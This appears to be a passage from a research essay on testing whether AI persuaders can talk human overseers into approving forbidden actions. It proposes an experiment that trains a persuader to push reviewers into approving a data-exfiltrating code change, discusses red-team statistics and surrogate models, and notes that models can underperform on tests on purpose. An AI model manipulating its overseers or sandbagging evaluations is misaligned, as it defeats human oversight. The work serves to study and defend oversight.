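Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, selected from those on which earlier research had found large effects. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no notice and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, and support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

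The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, said they had been. The quiz experiment also suggests that a label would have little effect, since about half of the people with a human persuader thought they were talking to an AI, and they were about as compliant as the rest.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning. The warning explained in a few sentences that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the AI would take made no detectable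 difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

A test for overseers should warn its participants. At least on political questions, the average effect measured with a warning may be about half that measured without one.

Warnings may not help as much with questions of fact. Orchinik and Rand caution that their result may not carry over to factual beliefs, because contested political issues usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. Costello, Pennycook and Rand gave believers in conspiracy theories a warning, and it made no clear difference. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students knew that their adviser might be wrong, and many still gave up a correct answer. Checking code is more like these cases than like a debate about housing policy.

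Halving each person's risk would also do little to protect a large amplification tree. If a warning lowers each person's chance of failing from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of at least one failure among 1,000 independent sub-questions falls from 63% to 39%.

A determined adversary might regain some of the influence that the warning removed, since neither experiment used a persuader that had practised on people who had read the warning. Such a persuader could learn to admit its bias at the start, for instance, and then seem honest about everything else. Warned people also did not cut the conversation short, as those who saw the chatbot's instructions sent slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the warning's effect may wear off as people get used to such notices, and an overseer would see one every day.

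### A complete protocol

The precedents suggest a design that researchers could run now. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. *Build the task.* Trained reviewers check 20 short changes to a program. A written rule tells them to reject any change that sends data outside the program, whatever anyone says in its favour, and one change plainly breaks the rule. Crowd workers who can't program check expense claims instead, and must reject any claim without a receipt. Everyone earns a £20 bonus for rejecting the forbidden item.
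2. *Measure honest mistakes.* Before the main study, 200 people do the task with no persuader. If more than two of them approve the forbidden item, the researchers make the violation more obvious and try again.
3. *Warn everybody.* The consent form says that an AI assistant will try to get participants to break the rule and may lie about anything to do with the task, including its own aims and what the researchers want. A short quiz checks that they have understood.
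4. *Let the persuader improve.* It talks to 3,000 crowd workers in ten rounds of 300. After each round, the researchers retrain it or rewrite its instructions based on what worked. One hundred trained reviewers join the last two rounds.
5. *Freeze it.* The researchers save the model, its instructions and its settings, and preregister the test, which means publishing the plan for collecting and analysing the data in advance.
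6. *Test it on new people.* Chance decides who meets the frozen persuader and who meets a neutral assistant that describes each item without arguing. Some of the crowd workers meet the persuader as it was before the first round.
7. *Debrief.* Participants first say in their own words why they approved or rejected the item. The researchers then explain everything, and contact them again a week later.

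| Stage | Crowd workers | Trained reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the persuader | 3,000 | 100 |
| Test with the frozen persuader | 1,000 | 300 |
| Test with the starting version | 1,000 | 0 |
| Test with a neutral assistant | 1,000 | 300 |

The study costs about £250,000 in wages and bonuses if sessions last an hour, crowd workers earn £12 an hour and reviewers earn £60. With 300 reviewers in each group, it has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their approvals from 1% to 5%. Among crowd workers, it has the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2.7%. If 12 of the 300 reviewers give in to the persuader, the estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 7%. If none does, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

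The group that meets the starting version is worth including because it shows how much the search improved the persuader. If the starting version succeeds with 3% of people and the frozen one with 15%, practice has made the persuader five times as effective, and more practice might help further. If both succeed with 3%, the search found no improvement, either because there was none to find or because the search was poor.

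When successes are rare, the search for effective strategies may well go poorly. If a round tests ten strategies on 30 people each, a strategy that works on 2% of people will produce no successes more than half the time. The persuader would then have almost nothing to learn from. Researchers can get a stronger signal by asking people after each message to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they are to approve the item. They should drop that question in the final test, because it might put participants back on their guard.

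The persuader also needs limits. A second model can block any message that contains a threat or touches on the participant's health or family, and a human monitor can watch for anything it misses. These limits narrow the attack class, so the researchers have to list them when they publish the result. Participants may leave at any time with full pay for the hour. To make sure nobody loses money by being manipulated, the researchers can pay the £20 to everyone once the study is over, including those who approved the item or left. But this adds a second deception, and if participants in later studies hear about it, they won't believe their bonus is at risk.

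Rules for stopping should be in the plan from the beginning:

- The monitor ends any session in which a participant seems distressed.
- The whole study pauses if more than one participant in 200 still reports distress after a week.
- The search ends early if a strategy works on more than half of 100 new people, because a stronger persuader would then add risk and teach the researchers little.
- The final test runs to its full size unless the monitor stops it for safety. The researchers do not see the number of approvals until it ends, so they cannot stop at a convenient moment.

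Before the first round, the researchers should decide which few people may read the successful conversations, and they should keep those conversations on a computer with no internet connection. One of the readers should come from outside the team and check that participants really gave in, since some may have pressed the wrong button or guessed that nothing was at stake. The frozen persuader is more dangerous than any single conversation, because it can write new messages for new people. The team should delete it once another group has repeated the test.

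### Whether giving in over £20 says much about higher stakes

People who give up £20 after an hour of argument might never approve something that could kill somebody. With only £20 at stake, they have little reason to sleep on the decision or look for a second opinion. The AI-box games are consistent with this objection, since Yudkowsky won both games played for $10 and $20 but only one of the three played for larger sums. Five games are far too few to support it, though. If the stakes made no difference, three wins in five games would still include both low-stakes games 30% of the time. The gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game also said later that he had gone in intending not to care about the money, so a large sum does not guarantee that a participant feels much is at stake.

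Low stakes also limit the arguments a persuader can use. An AI arguing over a made-up expense claim can't credibly say that patients will die if the reviewer delays or that the reviewer will lose their job, and it can't appeal to a year of good work together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that low stakes could make persuasion either easier or harder. Milgram's experiment showed that people do not reliably refuse to comply even when they believe the harm is serious.

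Researchers can test part of the objection by varying the bonus. Suppose 500 people stand to lose £1, another 500 stand to lose £10, and another 500 stand to lose £100. The bonuses would cost at most £55,500. If approvals fall from 20% to 5% as the bonus rises, the figure for £20 probably overstates how often people would give in when more is at stake. If approvals stay at 20%, the size of the bonus makes little difference over that range. The pattern might still change at stakes no experimenter can afford.

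Similar experiments can test the missing tools. Half of the participants could work with the assistant on ordinary reviews for a week before it asks them to break the rule, so that loyalty has some time to develop. For others, approving the item could take £20 from a charity they had chosen, so that they have to overcome their conscience as well as their financial interest.

An organisation that employs overseers could go further and run the test as an unannounced drill. Staff would agree in advance that some of the changes they review over the coming year will be fakes, and that an AI will argue for them. The organisation would ensure that a fake change could never run, even if approved. Reviewers would have good reason to treat each fake as real, so their ordinary fears and loyalties would affect their decisions. The main difficulty is the employer's power over participants. An outside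 team would have to hold the results and report only totals, because reviewers who expected their manager to see a failure might refuse to join, or might reject everything for a year.

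## How far measured rates can become bounds

If a persuader in such an experiment gets 12 of 300 reviewers to approve a forbidden change, the worst-case rate for similar reviewers is probably at least 2%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Even if nobody approves the change, a better persuader might succeed with all of them. A working attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case rate, but failed attacks give an upper bound only for the attack class and search budget the researchers tried.

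A lower bound found with a weak adversary also holds for every stronger one. The rate is defined as a maximum, and an adversary with more messages or more attempts can always do what a weaker one would have done, so its best result can't be worse. An upper bound carries over only to weaker adversaries, and the adversary people worry about is usually stronger than any persuader in an experiment.

Researchers could try to close this gap by extrapolating from small searches to large ones, by restricting the overseer to a set of messages small enough that every one can be tested, or by searching for attacks on a computer model of the reader.

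### How much a failed attack shows

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to learn whether it can. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a failed attempt provides. By the rule of three, about 300 failures in a row rule out a success rate of 1%, but the evidence is much weaker for rarer events. A run of 520 failures is about 14 times as likely if the true success rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

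A failed search is stronger evidence of safety if the search would nearly always find an existing weakness. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure makes the odds that the system is safe nine times higher. About 4,400 random attempts would all have to fail to provide equally strong evidence that a rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

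Nobody knows how often a search for manipulative messages would find a weakness in people, but researchers could estimate this by planting some. For example, they could secretly tell 5% of participants to approve the forbidden item if the persuader mentions a colleague's approval, and see whether the search finds this weakness. If it finds eight out of ten planted weaknesses, failing to find a real one divides the odds that such a weakness exists by five. This works only if the planted weaknesses resemble real ones, and the most worrying messages are those nobody has thought of. An AI persuader could also fail on purpose, since, as Kaur notes, models can underperform on tests they recognise.

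Statistical software can make a record with no successful attacks look like stronger evidence of a low rate than it is. In one such case from *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on language models, a common method based on resampling the data gave a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, but the exact upper confidence limit was 3.6%.

### Extrapolating from small searches to large ones

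Suppose researchers find that the best of 100 messages works on 1% of people and the best of 1,000 works on 3%. They could try to predict how well the best of a million would work by using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, so researchers can fit a curve to the top few results and ignore the others.

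Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to AI models that give dangerous answers only rarely:

1. They drew a sample of queries from one source and measured, for each query, the probability $p$ that the model would give the unwanted answer.
2. They converted each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. They took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high.
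4. They extended the line to estimate the score that only one query in $n$ would reach, for an $n$ much larger than the sample.

The straight line implies a simple rule for the best of $n$ queries, in which $c$ and $k$ are constants that come from the fit:

$$-\ln p_{\text{best}}(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\ln p_{\text{best}}$ by the same factor. In the message example, that factor is $\ln 0.03 / \ln 0.01$, or about 0.76. The table shows the forecasts if the best of 100 messages works on 1% of people and the best of 1,000 works on 2%, 3% or 4%.

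| Best of 1,000 (measured) | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| 3% | 7% | 13% | 21% |
| 4% | 11% | 21% | 33% |

The method worked fairly well on language models. Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A safety limit based on these forecasts would still need a generous margin.

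Forecasting is harder when each trial needs a person. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate a probability directly from the model, whereas researchers who study people have to count successes. If 1,000 messages each work on exactly 1% of people, and 100 people read each one, the ten highest scorers will show success rates of 4% or 5% through luck. A curve fitted to those ten points would reflect that luck, so researchers would have to retest the top scorers before fitting one. Even after 1,000 people have read a message and 30 have given in, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 4%, which includes the values in every row of the table.

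The researchers also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to counting human readers. They sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, and the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. Repeating this with people would take at least a million sessions, which would cost at least £3 million at £12 an hour and 15 minutes a session.

The forecast also assumes that a larger search draws from the same source as the smaller one. Jones and colleagues did not test adversaries that change their queries in response to what the model does. An adversary that learns from each batch of messages soon draws from a different source, and a message that works in a completely new way may lie far off the curve.

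Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extrapolated over repeated attempts on the same target in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 attempts at each harmful request to predict what share of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

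Their formula says that the share of targets still holding out shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $\alpha$ comes from the fit. If 30% hold out after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, then 15% hold out after 1,000 attempts and 2% after a million. The formula assumes that every target eventually gives in. *Depth, Not Breadth* allows for targets that never do, because many of its targets survived all 100 attempts. If 20% of targets are immune, the share holding out never drops below 20%, but a hundred attempts at each target may not be enough to tell the two cases apart. So a forecast for a million attempts could depend mostly on whether the researcher assumed that every target eventually gives in. Both methods suit a model of an overseer that can be reset between attempts better than a living overseer, who will remember the earlier ones.

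### Restricting what the overseer can read

Researchers would not need to extrapolate if they could test every message. Imagine an overseer who sees nothing but a form with ten boxes, each ticked or empty. The form carries 10 bits of information, so there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible messages. For 95% confidence that every message on the final list works on fewer than 1% of people, each message needs $n$ readers without a success, where

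$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/1024)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 987.7$$

That is 988 readers per message, or about a million trials in total. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about ten million.

The division by 1,024 is needed because the researchers would probably delete any message that succeeded and keep the rest. Testing a single message takes only 299 readers. But if all 1,024 messages worked on 1% of people and each had 299 readers, about 50 would succeed on none of their readers by chance, and the final list would contain only those messages. If the researchers instead rejected the whole list after a single success, 299 readers per message would be enough.

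At £12 an hour, a million five-minute sessions would cost £1 million, and ten million would cost £10 million. Each session would need a new person, because someone who has read one message may react differently to the next, so ten million sessions would need about as many people as live in Sweden. Some readers will also make honest mistakes. If one in 10,000 gives the wrong answer whatever the form shows, about 96 harmless messages will fail the test for the 1% limit, and the researchers will have to retest or drop them.

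A limit on each message's success rate is also not a limit on the success rate of an adversary that knows its reader. Suppose each of the 928 remaining messages works on one person in 10,000, and no two work on the same person. An adversary that can pick the right message for each person will succeed with about 9% of people, even though any single message rarely works.

The test covers only one context, such as an overseer reading a single form at the start of the day. An overseer who reads two forms in a row could see any of about a million pairs. Testing every pair to the same standard would take 1,678 readers each, or 1.8 billion trials in total.

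AI safety researchers call this kind of restriction low-bandwidth oversight, and Christiano's plan for security amplification relies on a version of it. His lists are much longer than 1,024 messages. Testing the $10^8$ queries that he feels fairly safe about would take 213 billion readings at the 1% standard, or about 26 for every person alive. His own test would have people look for attacks on one careful overseer, which requires far fewer readings but tells him less about anyone else.

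Even $10^8$ messages cover very little of what can be written. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives that many two-word phrases. It also gives $10^{40}$ ten-word sequences, and if only one in $10^{20}$ of them makes sense, $10^{20}$ sentences remain, which is too many for anyone to test one by one.

If the list of permitted questions is short enough to test, it is also short enough to answer in advance. *Universality and security amplification* points out that a developer could record the human answer to every permitted question and use the resulting lookup table in place of the overseer. Flattery and persistence would not change the table's answers, and several people could check each entry without time pressure. But anyone who believes that a low-bandwidth overseer can supervise difficult work must then also believe that many copies of a fixed table can.

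Some tasks can still be done this way. To decide whether a picture shows a cat, a tree of such overseers could ask whether it has pointed ears, then whether two lines meet at a sharp angle, and finally what colour a single pixel is. But the tree cannot make judgements that depend on seeing the whole. An experienced reviewer may sense that a program looks wrong without knowing which line is to blame, but no overseer in the tree would see the whole program. The overseers could consult outside experts, as they might consult a dictionary to translate French, but the answers could contain an attack. Christiano accepts that he would have to trade off the benefits of outside information against its risks.

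A safe list of messages doesn't guarantee a safe tree either. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which action is best according to the answer. Both questions look harmless, and everyone may answer honestly, but if the first answer is slightly wrong, the group will work hard towards the wrong goal. Testing individual readers would not reveal this problem.

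### Searching for attacks on a model of the reader

A surrogate, a computer model of human responses, lets researchers try millions of ordinary sentences at little cost. Dezfouli and colleagues showed that attacks trained on a surrogate can work on people in simple tasks. But failing to find a message that fools the surrogate is informative about people only if whatever fools people also fools the surrogate. The best evidence on whether it does comes from research on pictures.

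In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs until ten image-recognition models mistook, say, a cat for a dog. To bring the models closer to human vision, they blurred the models' input the way the eye blurs the edges of a scene. The altered photographs also fooled two models that hadn't been used to create them, between 57% and 89% of the time. The researchers then showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes than when they saw photographs with the same alterations added upside down. When neither available answer was right, they tended to choose the one the alteration was meant to suggest.

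People with unlimited time generally saw the photographs correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people who have time to look may be robust, or may be just as vulnerable to other alterations that these models could not help find. Both possibilities remain open whenever a search on a surrogate fails.

Later work found small effects without a time limit. Three experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) each had about 390 participants, who compared two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the version that the models predicted about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest alterations, people in one experiment followed the prediction 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a model that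 had not been used to find the alterations. The correlation between an image's effect on people and its effect on such a model was only 0.13 to 0.29. The models predicted the direction of the effect but were poor at predicting its size or which images would work best.

Small alterations designed with a better surrogate can affect people much more than those results might suggest, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They kept the total change to each picture within a limit where most researchers presumed human vision to be stable. Alterations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Within the same limit, alterations designed with a network of the same design that had been trained on altered pictures changed about 90% of people's answers. When these alterations were aimed at a particular wrong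 answer out of nine, people gave it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

A researcher who had only the ordinary network would have reported a false upper bound, even though every measurement was correct. But the 90% figure may overstate how far people can be fooled. A picture of a dog altered until it resembles a cat is partly a picture of a cat, so people who call it a cat are not entirely wrong. A search for persuasive text could similarly overstate how far people can be manipulated if it turned a bad argument into a good one.

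Searches usually find the surrogate's own errors first, because those errors are more common than real weaknesses in people. Suppose that ten messages in a million work on people, and that the surrogate responds to all ten but also to one in 1,000 of the others. The search will return about 1,010 messages, of which only ten work on people. An adversary that sends ten of the 1,010 at random has less than a 10% chance of including one that works.

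False alarms like these cost researchers money but do not mislead them for long, because they can test all 1,010 messages on people. At 100 people per message, that takes 101,000 sessions, compared with 100 million for the full million messages. A surrogate can therefore be very useful for finding lower bounds. The opposite error, where a message works on people but not on the surrogate, can make an upper bound too low. The search discards such messages, so testing the ones it returns cannot reveal them.

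Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, measured how badly surrogates can do on images found by a search. They generated 1,008 images, each of which made two of four image-recognition models disagree, and asked 60 people which model's answer was right. On the images designed to make it disagree with another model, each model predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people predicted them about 86% of the time. The models' average had to be close to 50%, because people chose between the two models' answers and so always matched one of them. Strikingly, though, none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer test used 17 models that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3%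 of the time.

Surrogates for readers of text are less mature. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes a simulated listener that keeps an explicit network of related beliefs and updates it after each message. A language model rated this listener 81 out of 100 for how human it seemed, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary language models playing the part. But the new listener was barely better than the ordinary ones at matching particular people who had started from similar beliefs. Its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary listeners and 0.151 when another real person was used as the prediction. This pilot comparison covered only one topic.

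The ordinary language models did nearly as well on that measure, even though they often changed their minds when the persuader just repeated that the claim was true or false. In one case, repetition moved a listener's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while a real argument from GPT-5 left it at 0.03. A persuader that only repeated itself ranked first or second out of six against the ordinary listeners and last against the new one. An adversary trained on the ordinary listeners would probably learn to repeat itself, and anyone who then tested it on people might wrongly conclude that people are hard to manipulate. The researchers warn against using an unfaithful simulator as a training target, and leave to future work whether persuaders trained on simulators succeed with real people.

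### What could expose a false bound

The three methods limit different things and fail in different ways:

| Method | What it limits | Key assumption | Cost | What would expose a false bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The best of many messages from one source | Large searches follow the same curve as small ones | £300,000 for 1,000 messages with 100 readers each, plus retests | A search ten times as large that beats the forecast |
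| Restricted channel | Every message on a short list, in one context | Nothing else reaches the overseer | About a million trials for a 1% limit, ten million for 0.1% | A success in a new context, or a message from outside the list |
| Surrogate | Messages that would fool the surrogate | Whatever fools people also fools the surrogate | Computing time, plus human tests of the best candidates | A message that works on people although the surrogate resisted it |

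Only the restricted channel gives a strict upper bound, and it sacrifices most of what makes a human overseer useful. The other two methods produce forecasts, which researchers can test by looking for cases where they fail. To test a surrogate, a second team could search for manipulative messages by hand or with a different model, then check whether the surrogate would have caught them. Gaziv and colleagues in effect ran this kind of test on the ordinary network.

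### Whether several reviewers share one weakness

A company could also require several people to approve each risky change separately. If a message works on 10% of reviewers and the company picks three at random, the message will work on all three 0.1% of the time. More generally, if every available message works on at most a share $R$ of reviewers, the chance that a message works on all $k$ randomly chosen reviewers is at most $R^k$.

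This could let us establish upper bounds with far fewer trials. For the list of 1,024 messages, it takes 95 readers per message, or about 97,000 trials, to show that each works on fewer than 10% of people. With three reviewers, the limit falls to 0.1%, which would take ten million trials to show for a single reviewer.

Extra reviewers help much less against a message that works on nearly everyone. A message that works on 90% of reviewers fools all three reviewers 73% of the time. An average success rate can hide this problem. If one message in nine works on 90% of reviewers and the others work on nobody, the average is 10%, but a random message fools all three reviewers 8% of the time, compared with 0.1% if every message worked on 10% of reviewers.

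Shared circumstances can also invalidate the calculation. If a deadline makes all three reviewers approve everything on one day in 100, adding reviewers under the same deadline cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. An adversary that can write to each reviewer separately can send each a different message, so $R$ has to be the personalised rate.

Researchers can measure how much reviewers' weaknesses overlap by giving the same message to pairs of reviewers who don't talk to each other. Let $q$ be the share of reviewers who give in to a message, and $\bar q$ its average across messages. The variance of $q$ across messages is the share of pairs in which both reviewers give in, minus $\bar q^2$. Dividing this variance by $\bar q(1-\bar q)$ gives a correlation between 0 and 1. If 10% of reviewers give in overall and both members of a pair give in 5% of the time, the variance is 0.05 − 0.01 =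 0.04, and the correlation is 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44. If their failures were unrelated, both would give in only 1% of the time.

The messages in this test should come from a persuader that has already practised on people. Searching for persuasive messages favours ones that work on nearly everyone, so testing with ordinary messages may make reviewers look more independent than they are. Researchers could train the persuader on programmers and test it on lawyers to see whether a mixed panel is safer. They could also compare pairs of reviewers who work on the same day with pairs who work on different days, to see how much of the correlation comes from shared circumstances.

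The results of Reznik and colleagues suggest that two people will often see the same thing in an odd picture, and that a machine would differ more from a human reviewer than a second person would. But agreeing about an odd picture isn't the same as sharing a mistake, and a machine is easier to search for weaknesses because an adversary may be able to query it millions of times. Pairing a person with a machine also fails if one message works on both, and the photographs that Elsayed and colleagues altered to fool machines also misled some people.
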